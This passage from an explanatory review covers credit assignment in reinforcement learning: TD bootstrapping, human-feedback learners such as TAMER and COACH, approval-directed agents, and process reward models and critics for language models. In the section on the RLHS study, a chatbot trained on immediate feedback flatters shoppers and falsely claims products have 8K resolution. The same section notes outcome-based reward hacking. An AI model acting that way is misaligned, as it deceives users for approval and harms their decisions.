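In the giant maze, the method succeeded 75.7 per cent of the time with 64-step recorded segments, about twice the best n-step result. It also kept the value estimates within the possible range. All rewards in this maze are −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive. With one-step TD, however, the average estimate rose above zero in 14 of 15 runs and diverged to magnitudes above 900. On five other groups of OGBench tasks, with one common way of choosing actions, average success was 48.6 per cent for one-step TD, 54.5 per cent for eight-step TD and 71.2 per cent for the new method. Training with the new method was about 5 per cent slower.

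The inequality holds on average but not for every recording. If U gave a reward of 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, a lucky recording would have a return of 16.2 and raise the estimate for going right to more than its true value of 8.1. An unlucky recording would trigger no penalty in the other direction, so only the ordinary TD error could correct the estimate. Abraham and colleagues prove that this bias stays bounded however long the segments are. When they added random noise to the robots' actions, their method did at least as well as one-step TD at every noise level they tried.

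### Fewer estimates in a chain

Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, combines subgoals with chunks and counts how many bootstraps each scheme has to chain together. Let T be the length of the task, c the number of steps between subgoals and k the length of a chunk. The last column uses the paper's settings for the humanoid mazes, c = 100 and k = 5, with a task of 4,000 steps:

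| Scheme | Chained bootstraps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | T | 4,000 |
| Chunks | T/k | 800 |
| Subgoals | T/c + c | 140 |
| Subgoals and chunks | T/c + c/k | 60 |

With subgoals, one critic learns values from one subgoal to the next and another learns values on the way to each subgoal, so the lengths of their two bootstrap chains add instead of multiplying. If each bootstrap adds at most a fixed error, the best choice of c makes the total error grow with √(T/k) instead of T. Jawaid offers this as intuition, because neural networks may not keep the error per bootstrap within that limit.

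On nine OGBench tasks, the combined method succeeded 53 per cent of the time on average, compared with 42 per cent for a similar method that uses subgoals without chunks. In the giant humanoid maze, the rates were 33 and 10 per cent. Results were mixed on tasks that require manipulating objects. On the 24-button puzzle, the combined method reached 1 per cent, while a method whose critic looks 25 steps ahead but whose policy commits to only five reached 16 per cent. Each result is an average of only four training runs.

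The comparison also suggests that the number of bootstraps isn't the only factor that affects results. When k = 5, chunking without subgoals needs a fifth as many bootstraps as one-step TD, yet it averaged 2 per cent over the nine tasks, while a one-step method averaged 13 per cent.

In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) shorten the chain much further. They define the value of reaching a goal d steps away as γᵈ, so the value of a recorded path is the product of the values of its two halves. Their algorithm, DCRL, repeatedly splits each path in half until it reaches single steps, which have the known value γ. It then learns values from the shortest pieces to the longest, so it updates each estimate only after the two estimates it depends on. A path of 4,000 steps needs 12 levels of splitting.

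Recorded paths may contain detours, and the product gives only the value of the path the recorded agent took. DCRL therefore has a second training objective, which uses n-step targets to find shorter routes by joining pieces of different recordings.

Jeon and Lee repeated the combination-lock test with up to 2,048 states. DCRL's value errors stayed fairly flat as the lock grew, while the errors of n-step TD, also with n = 64, rose quickly. On five of the hardest OGBench tasks, DCRL averaged a 64 per cent success rate, compared with 55 for SHARSA, 49 for n-step TD and 11 for one-step TD. In the giant humanoid maze, DCRL reached 93 per cent.

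The order of learning seems to matter more than the exact length of the chain. When Jeon and Lee reversed the order, so that DCRL learned long paths before the short ones they depend on, success in that maze fell from 93 to 18 per cent. When they split paths at random points instead of the middle, which makes the chains longer, success was still 92 per cent.

The product rule assumes that actions have predictable results, because when chance is involved, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. DCRL also did worse than SHARSA at moving cubes. It scored 37 per cent to SHARSA's 74 with four cubes, and 5 per cent to SHARSA's 15 with eight. These tasks are shorter than the maze, so length alone can't explain why they are hard.

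### Errors from a hidden part of the state

A critic can also be badly wrong because it doesn't have the whole state. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) calculates the effect exactly for a small control problem. An agent pushes on a quantity v to keep it near zero, while a second quantity that the agent can't observe also pushes on v. The agent's penalty grows with the square of v and the square of its own push. Its policy is a single number, the gain, which sets how hard it pushes back for a given v.

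The best gain is about 1.65. Its cost is only 10.4 per cent higher than the ideal controller's, so the agent can do well without observing the second quantity. But when the agent learns from a TD(0) critic, its training updates average to zero only at a gain of 24.8, where the cost is 35 per cent higher than at the best gain.

The critic causes this even though its formula can represent the true values exactly. On average, the hidden push cancels the agent's push, so v tends to stay near its current value. Because the critic's only input is v, its estimates attribute this persistence to v itself and greatly overstate how much worse a large v is than a small one. At the best gain, the estimated values curve 15 times as sharply as the true ones (16.7 instead of 1.11), and the agent learns to push too hard.

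Gözel started six simulated agents at the best gain, and all six moved away from it, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. There is no proof that they would eventually reach 24.8. Using more actual rewards before bootstrapping moves the resting point back to the best gain. In experiments with neural networks, longer look-ahead also helped, but giving the agent a memory of past observations did not. Bootstrapping had the same weakness in Sutton's board game when the bad position was not a Markov state.

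### Where one-step targets work well

On shorter tasks, one-step TD can make good use of more data. Park and colleagues repeated their experiments with two cubes instead of eight and 16 buttons instead of 20, using recordings from the same scripts. The standard methods, including those with one-step targets, generally improved with more data. On a nine-button puzzle, Song and colleagues got 100 per cent with one-step TD and 63 per cent with action chunks.

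Longer targets can also need more data. With only a million transitions on the 20-button puzzle, one-step TD had a 17 per cent success rate, while n-step TD never succeeded. N-step TD did better than one-step TD only with ten million transitions or more. Park and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that long horizons need not be a fundamental obstacle, although nobody had yet turned that work into a deep learning method that avoids the problem.

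The convergence theorems show that one-step targets are exact in principle. But with a neural network and limited training, an action's score becomes less reliable the more estimates lie between it and the rewards. A policy that learns from these scores one action at a time can't correct them, but the developer can improve the critic with longer targets, multi-step penalties or a better order of learning. These methods change how the critic learns its values, so the policy can still receive a single score for each action.

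## Human approval as an estimate of long-run value

People can also score an agent's actions one at a time, for example by praising or scolding each move a robot makes. A trainer who praises a robot for turning towards the door usually does so because the turn will help the robot leave the room. The praise reflects what the trainer expects to happen next, which makes it an estimate of value. Several early systems nevertheless fed such feedback into standard reinforcement learning algorithms as if it were reward.

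### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a learner built on this idea. The trainer presses one key to praise the agent and another to criticise it. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Its discount factor is 0, so it does not add up predicted feedback over time. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before pressing a key, so the agent only has to learn the trainer's labels from examples, without working out which earlier action deserves credit for a later result.

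The trainer's reaction time still delays the feedback slightly. In Mountain Car, one of the test tasks, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, faster than anyone can respond, so TAMER spreads the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the trainer presses nothing, TAMER learns nothing from that step, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

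Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained agents to drive the car. At least a quarter of each group did not know how to program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game. An earlier method that learned values from the game's own rewards cleared five lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent. The trainers' foresight may have limited how well the agents played, although TAMER's simple linear model may also have contributed.

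### What happens when an agent adds up approval

Adding one action to the earlier example shows why TAMER's discount factor matters. Suppose the agent can also wait in T, which gives no reward and leaves it in T. If it waits once and then acts optimally, it gets T's value of 9 one step later, so Q*(T, wait) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A trainer who scores actions by their exact Q* values gives 8.1 to waiting, 9 to going on to U, and 10 to the final action in U.

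| Plan in T | Score for the next action | Discounted sum of scores | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to U | 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 | 9 |
| Wait for ever | 8.1 | 8.1/(1 − 0.9) = 81 | 0 |

A one-step learner goes on because 9 is greater than 8.1. A learner that adds up discounted scores waits forever and never collects the 10 in U. All the scores are correct, but 8.1 is the value of waiting once and then going on. A learner that keeps waiting counts the same future reward again at every step.

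To stop this, the trainer would have to give waiting a score below 1.8, far below its true value. With any higher score, the agent gets a larger total by waiting once and then going on than by going on immediately. A trainer therefore has to give inaccurate scores to an agent that adds them up.

### Which discount factor suits human feedback

People make this problem worse by praising more than they criticise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), found that 45 of 46 trainers in earlier TAMER experiments gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. With γ = 1, an agent can collect unlimited praise by repeating any loop that earns more praise than criticism, much as the simulated bicycle rode in circles. Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem. It can also occur with γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average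 of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may be more than any path to the goal.

Earlier projects had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, which is low for reinforcement learning, but nobody had compared them systematically. Knox and Stone first trained agents with different discount factors, using each of 19 models of human feedback from the Mountain Car experiment as the reward. Performance fell as γ rose, even though the agents collected more predicted praise. With γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 1, all 19 did.

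However, the trainers behind those models had taught agents with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents online, and each agent used one of five discount factors from the start. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest path took 19 steps. Training ended after the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

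Success rates fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose from 0 through 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 to 1. Agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than agents with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but with only seven to ten trainers per group, the experiment could not have detected a small difference. The feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who mostly criticised, half created one.

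*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a drawback of training with γ = 0. The trainer has to micromanage the agent, teaching it the right action in every part of the task. An agent that looks ahead could learn from feedback about the goal alone and find another route if something blocked its usual path.

Such an agent can learn from human feedback if reaching the goal does not end the task. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone sent the agent back to the start after each arrival and let it continue to collect feedback. Agents with discount factors below 1, including γ = 0.99, then generally did well. The same change would work in the example, because if U led back to S and the trainer kept the same scores, going round the loop from T would have a discounted sum of about 90.6, more than the 81 for waiting.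 But the result depended on thorough planning. When the agent updated its values mostly for nearby states, as many algorithms do, the excess of praise caused problems again.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's behaviour

TAMER assumes that a trainer gives the same feedback for the same action in the same state throughout training, apart from gradual changes in their standards. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give feedback this way. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that included treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock.

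For the first two episodes, a trainer saw a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog that took a needlessly long way round them, or a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the long way round. These are the trainers' ratings of its first step:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
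| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to criticise it otherwise. This roughly matches the step's advantage under the dog's current policy. Suppose three actions in a state have values of 1, 5 and 9. The middle action has an advantage of 4 if the agent always takes the worst action, but −4 once the agent has learned to take the best one. The best action's advantage also shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, which would explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on, although they may also get tired.

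Trainers' ratings do not match the advantage exactly. A dog's usual step has an advantage of zero, but trainers of the "alright" dog gave that step a clearly negative rating. They may have been comparing it with the best route as well as with the dog's habits.

MacGlashan and colleagues used the idea in an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In a standard actor-critic method, a critic calculates a TD error after each step, and this error is an estimate of the action's advantage. COACH removes the critic and puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

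θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and ∇π(a|s) is the change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for the agent taking some actions more often than others. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates increase the agent's expected long-run return until no small change in the policy can improve it. Feedback equal to Q under the current policy has the same effect, because Q and the advantage differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state.

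A trainer who gives such feedback has to adjust it as the agent's policy changes. In the version of the example with a worthless exit from T, the trainer should at first criticise going right in S, because that action's advantage is negative. After the agent learns to continue from T, the advantage becomes positive, and the trainer should praise the same action. The trainer in effect recalculates Q after each policy improvement, as policy iteration does.

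MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of them trained it in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simplest behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer rewarded the TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball. When the trainer later gave a single, weaker reward for the same behaviour, the robot drove forward because TAMER treated the smaller number as a lower score. With COACH, any praise strengthens an action. The comparison used one expert trainer and did not report success rates.

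COACH's guarantee is also weaker than the word "Convergent" in its full name suggests. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the trainer's feedback follows the reward, the advantage or the desired policy. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three kinds of feedback.

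### Preferences as advantages

Instead of scoring single actions, people can compare two short pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer. Developers often train language models on such comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The learner gives each step a score g and adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons, using this model of how people choose:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−D), where D = Σg(first) − Σg(second)

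The usual assumption is that g is a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that g is better understood as the advantage under the best policy. On this view, people prefer the piece of behaviour that loses less return relative to that policy. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and two pieces of behaviour start from the same place. In the first, the agent takes two steps towards its goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people have no preference. But most people would prefer the first, because it leaves the agent four steps closer to the goal than the second does.

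The training procedure is the same under both interpretations. If people judge by advantage, a developer who treats g as a reward is adding up advantages. Knox and colleagues note that this is harmless if the advantages are exact, because exact advantages equal rewards shaped with V*. In T, going on has an advantage of 0 and waiting has an advantage of −0.9, so a learner that adds up advantages still goes on.

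But comparisons between pieces of equal length cannot determine the exact advantages, because adding 2 to every score changes both totals equally and fits the comparisons just as well. In T, going on then scores 2 and waiting scores 1.1, while the score in U is 2. The discounted sum is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 for going on and 1.1/(1 − 0.9) = 11 for waiting forever. A learner that adds up the discounted scores therefore waits, whereas a one-step learner still goes on because 2 is greater than 1.1.

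Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with computer-generated preferences that followed the advantage model. One learner took the action with the highest g, and the other maximised the sum of g. Their performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which learner did better by checking whether some loop had a positive total score and whether the best policy ended the task. A positive loop made the summing learner go on for ever, which helped only when the best policy did not end the task.

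Adding examples of finished tasks to the training data, with a score of zero for every step after the end, reduced the error but did not remove it. Knox and colleagues consider one-step choice simpler and preferable if people's preferences reflect advantages.

This interpretation may also explain a puzzle about RLHF. Developers of conversational models such as ChatGPT commonly treated each reply as a complete task, which amounts to γ = 0, even though a conversation has many turns. This ignores a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation if g is a reward, but an advantage already includes that effect, so choosing the reply with the highest g is correct if g is an advantage. Knox and colleagues rely on an earlier study in which the advantage model predicted human preferences better than the reward model did, and they did not test this explanation on language models.

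### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later helped develop RLHF, proposed building advanced AI systems that choose actions by predicted approval. For each available action, an approval-directed agent predicts how highly its overseer would rate that action after considering it at length, perhaps for several hours, whereas a trainer using TAMER reacts within a second. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating. His later post *Abstract approval-direction* describes this as choosing the action that the operator would consider best "upon reflection". The overseer can rate a few actions, and the agent can learn from those ratings to predict the others.

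In this design, the overseer provides the foresight by giving higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences. The agent needs to predict the rating but does not have to search for actions that bring about a particular outcome. Christiano argued that if the overseer's ratings are coherent, repeatedly taking highly rated steps leads to overall behaviour that the overseer approves of. If the ratings are exact, this follows from the result that choosing the action with the highest Q* value at each step is optimal.

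The overseer's foresight limits the agent. In chess, the agent would play the moves the overseer considers good, even when other moves are better. Christiano wrote that the quality of the agent's decisions is limited by whichever is less capable, the agent or the overseer. He hoped to raise this limit by starting with simple agents and human overseers and improving both together, with the overseer staying somewhat ahead.

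An overseer who rates actions doesn't have to define a good outcome for the entire future, as the designer of a powerful goal-directed agent might have to. But the overseer still has to predict what each available action would lead to, including what the agent would do next.

The ratings also have to reflect how much better one action is than another. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for crossing safely, 0.9 for the detour and −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes the detour. Christiano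 expected approval-directed agents to be safer than goal-directed ones, but this is still disputed.

### How well people foresee consequences

Approval can replace the agent's foresight only if people can predict what its actions will lead to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a difficult case, in which people's predictions depend on information from the agent itself. A chatbot advised shoppers on three products. It could see each product's price and eight features, but shoppers had to ask it about the features. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one product or nothing.

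A utility score measured how well the shopper did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on comparisons between conversations. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, evaluated the conversations and simulated the outcomes of shoppers' decisions. Some chatbots learned from immediate feedback, given after the shopper's decision but before the outcome. Others learned from hindsight feedback, given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. Then 200 people each used one of two trained chatbots and rated it from 1 to 5, once before and once after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the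 product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, although one had left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, the first rating had no significant correlation with utility. In simulations, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while utility fell, and the same happened with restaurant recommendations and course advice. In one conversation, none of the products had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback told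 the shopper that none did.

The errors in immediate feedback were systematic because a shopper's expectations depend on what the chatbot has told them, so training on those expectations rewards the chatbot for raising them. The simulated outcome depends on what the shopper buys and on the product's actual features, and the chatbot cannot change those features by describing them differently. The simulation may contain mistakes, but false claims do not increase the chatbot's reward. Hindsight feedback replaces part of the evaluator's guess with a simulated result, much as a longer target replaces part of a critic's guess with actual rewards.

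These numbers do not measure how well an informed overseer would predict consequences, because the shoppers knew little beyond what the chatbot told them. People also tested only the finished chatbots, while a language model supplied the training feedback. The consequence was also simple, since one fact about the product determined whether the purchase was suitable. Liang and colleagues expect tasks with several stages to need simulations that adapt to the situation. Feedback based on outcomes also carries the opposite risk, a form of reward hacking in which the agent learns to produce good-looking results by means the overseer would not have approved in advance.

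## Step-by-step evaluators in the training of language models

A single score for a finished text doesn't show which part is responsible for it. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it may write dozens of reasoning steps before a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Developers often train a second model, a process reward model (PRM), to score each step. An outcome reward model (ORM) instead scores a whole solution for correctness. In both cases the state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next step or token. Without discounting, the value of a state is the probability that the language model will reach the right answer from there.

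Scores from different PRMs estimate different things. Suppose a developer has the model finish a partial solution eight times, and six completions end in the right answer. The model then writes one more step, and only two of eight completions from there succeed.

| What the score estimates | Score for this step |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 if the step is right, 0 if it contains a mistake |
| Chance of a right answer after the step | 2/8 = 0.25 |
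| Progress, the change in that chance | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 |

The progress score is a rough estimate of the step's advantage, with a standard error of about 0.22 because there are so few completions. The completions also don't show whether the step is correct. The step might contain a mistake that the model sometimes corrects later, or it might be true but lead to a method the model is bad at.

### Correctness labels from people

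*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two types of reward model on grade-school math problems. Annotators read a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest counted as incorrect. The PRM was trained to predict these labels on 1,560 annotated solutions.

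Training with the PRM treated every step as a separate episode, which is one-step choice with γ = 0. The language model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, a program kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the model later learned to imitate the solutions built this way. The ORM also scored every step, but it was trained on whether the whole solution reached the right answer, so its step scores estimated the chance of success.

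| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer reward | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

All four versions also used a reward model to choose among 96 finished solutions. The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy. The 3.8 per cent would fall to 0.5 per cent if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 7.1 per cent if one was enough. The ORM did about as well as the PRM, and its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that this might be specific to their dataset.

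In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected human labels for harder competition problems and trained reward models based on GPT-4. Their PRM was clearly better than their ORM at picking out correct solutions. The training sets for these two large models were not directly comparable, so the researchers also trained small models on labels from a large reward model instead of people.

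### Labels from sampled completions

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with the procedure from the example. A language model completed each partial solution eight times, and the results determined the label for the latest step. A "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of value. A "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds.

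Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these fitted more easily into standard language-model training, but hard labels are lenient. If each completion has a 0.25 chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the harmful step in the example would usually get the same label as a good one. In effect, a hard label estimates the value of a much stronger policy that gets eight attempts and needs only one success.

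Reinforcement learning with this PRM still raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on grade-school problems and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on competition problems. With an ORM, the model reached 81.8 and 31.3 per cent.

Later tests suggest that Math-Shepherd's PRM misses most mistakes. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that on PRM800K, a collection of solutions with human step labels, this PRM located the mistake in 14.0 per cent of the faulty solutions. A PRM trained on human labels located it in 43.4 per cent, and DeepCritic's best model, which writes a critique of the solution, did so in 49.6 per cent. The labels can't account for the whole gap between the two PRMs, because the one trained on human labels also started from a newer model specialised in mathematics and had learned from PRM800K itself.

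### Making neighbouring scores agree

If step scores are values, each should agree with the next, so developers can also train a PRM with temporal-difference learning. *TDRM* (2025) takes this approach, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) credits it with smoothing a PRM's scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also connects reward models with values that are coherent over time. Smooth scores can still be wrong, as Samuel's checkers program showed, so training must also tie them to the final answers.

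*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) connects the scores in another way. Its model predicts, for each step t, the probability h(t) that the solution first goes wrong there. The probability that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is then

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

If three steps have values of 0, 0.5 and 0.2, S(3) is 0.4. Training raises S(T) for solutions with the right answer. For solutions with a wrong answer, it lowers S(T) and raises the probability that the first mistake is at the labelled step. The scores therefore depend on both step labels and final answers.

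### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a step should be scored by its progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of success. The chance of success after a step depends partly on how promising the solution already was. If steps are scored by that chance, a step that lowers it by 0.05 from a good position can score higher than one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor position. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions would then discard the more useful step. Among steps from the same position, both scoring methods give the same ranking.

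Progress also depends on which model finishes the solution. If it is the model in training, progress scores add nothing new, because ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers already credits each step, on average, with its advantage. Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress with a different policy, which they called the prover. One way to build a prover is to let the same model make K attempts and keep the best. With perfect selection, this raises a success chance of p to 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table gives the progress score of a harmful step for two models, one whose success chance falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and one whose chance falls from 0.05 to 0.01:

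| Attempts | From 0.75 to 0.25 | From 0.05 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| 32 | 0.00 | −0.53 |

A prover that is too strong succeeds from almost anywhere, and one that is too weak nearly always fails, so in both cases the success rate barely differs between good and bad steps. In a search experiment with the smallest model, a prover given four attempts worked better than one given two or 32. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question, which scores highly because a strong prover can still solve the problem from there.

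In reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues added the prover's progress scores to the usual reward for the final answer. Models with two and nine billion parameters became over 7 per cent more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one learned about six times as fast. Earlier automated PRMs had gained only 1 to 2 per cent. The two-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both models, although both soon became stronger than it. A progress score affects the update only for the step that received it, while the final reward affects the update for every step that led to it, so the method combines one-step training with ordinary long-horizon training.

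### The critic in PPO and its absence in GRPO

PPO, the algorithm behind much of the early reinforcement learning on language models, has a step-level evaluator of its own. Its critic is a second network that reads the text so far and predicts the final reward. Before the last token there is usually no reward, and developers commonly set γ to 1, so the TD error for a token is simply the critic's estimate after the token minus its estimate before it. This is a progress score for a single token. PPO usually combines it with later TD errors:

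Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

If the sum is positive, training makes the token more likely. With λ = 1, the sum is the final reward minus the estimate before the token, as in the drive-home example. With a smaller λ, the sum depends more on the critic's estimates.

The critic is expensive. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the model in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without one. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets the advantage

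A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a harmful step, GRPO reinforces that step along with the rest. The step becomes less likely only over many samples, because answers that contain it fail more often than others.

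*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that uses a PRM. This version normalises the step scores and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onward. If the scores estimate the chance of success, this sum counts the same final answer several times, which is the error an agent makes when it adds up approval.

### How well critics predict

GRPO's success raised the question of whether the critic had been contributing much. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared critics' estimates with close approximations of the true values. They got these approximations by having a seven-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution to competition problems 256 times.

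The critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for 65 per cent of states at the end of training, and for fewer earlier in training. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same position, the critic picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of the run. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because late steps vary more and resemble the training data less.

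This critic looked well trained by the standard measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns across the tasks. A critic can do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, but choosing between steps requires it to detect much smaller differences, and most steps barely changed the chance of success. This critic's errors evidently cancelled less than TD-Gammon's, which mostly cancelled when it compared similar positions.

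VinePPO replaces the critic with nine sampled completions per step and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for 70 to 90 per cent of states. Models trained with it were more accurate on test problems than those trained with PPO or GRPO. Sampling made each training iteration take up to twice as long for the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller one. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and a third with the smaller. The method only works where a developer can restart from any intermediate state, which is easy with text but often impossible with a robot.

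### Repairing the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to how developers trained the critic. They usually started it from a reward model trained to score finished answers, which gave low scores to unfinished text. The critic's estimates therefore rose along the answer, which made the early tokens look better than they were, and the model's answers became shorter. The usual λ of 0.95 also weakened the final reward by a factor of about 170 over 100 tokens, so the critic learned mostly from its own estimates.

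The VC-PPO method first trains the critic on the actual returns of a fixed policy. The critic then continues to learn from full returns (λ = 1), while the policy uses a λ slightly below 1. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6 per cent, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. When the policy also used λ = 1, VC-PPO's score fell to 29.4. The critic thus learned better without bootstrapping, while the policy benefited from relying partly on the critic. VC-PPO beat GRPO only in mathematics, and the two were about equal on science questions and programming.

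*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a λ that depends on the length l of the answer, λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l). This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the final reward still reaches the early tokens. These are average scores on the 2024 AIME for models with 32 billion parameters:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO, a later method without a critic | 50 |
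| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |

Part of VAPO's lead comes from changes unrelated to the critic. For example, its score drops to 46 without the change that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Neither study repeated VinePPO's test of ranking candidate steps, so it remains unclear how well the repaired critics distinguish one step from another.

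*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) keeps the critic's predictions within a fixed range. Some variants also give the critic the reference answer or the official solution, which the policy never receives.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

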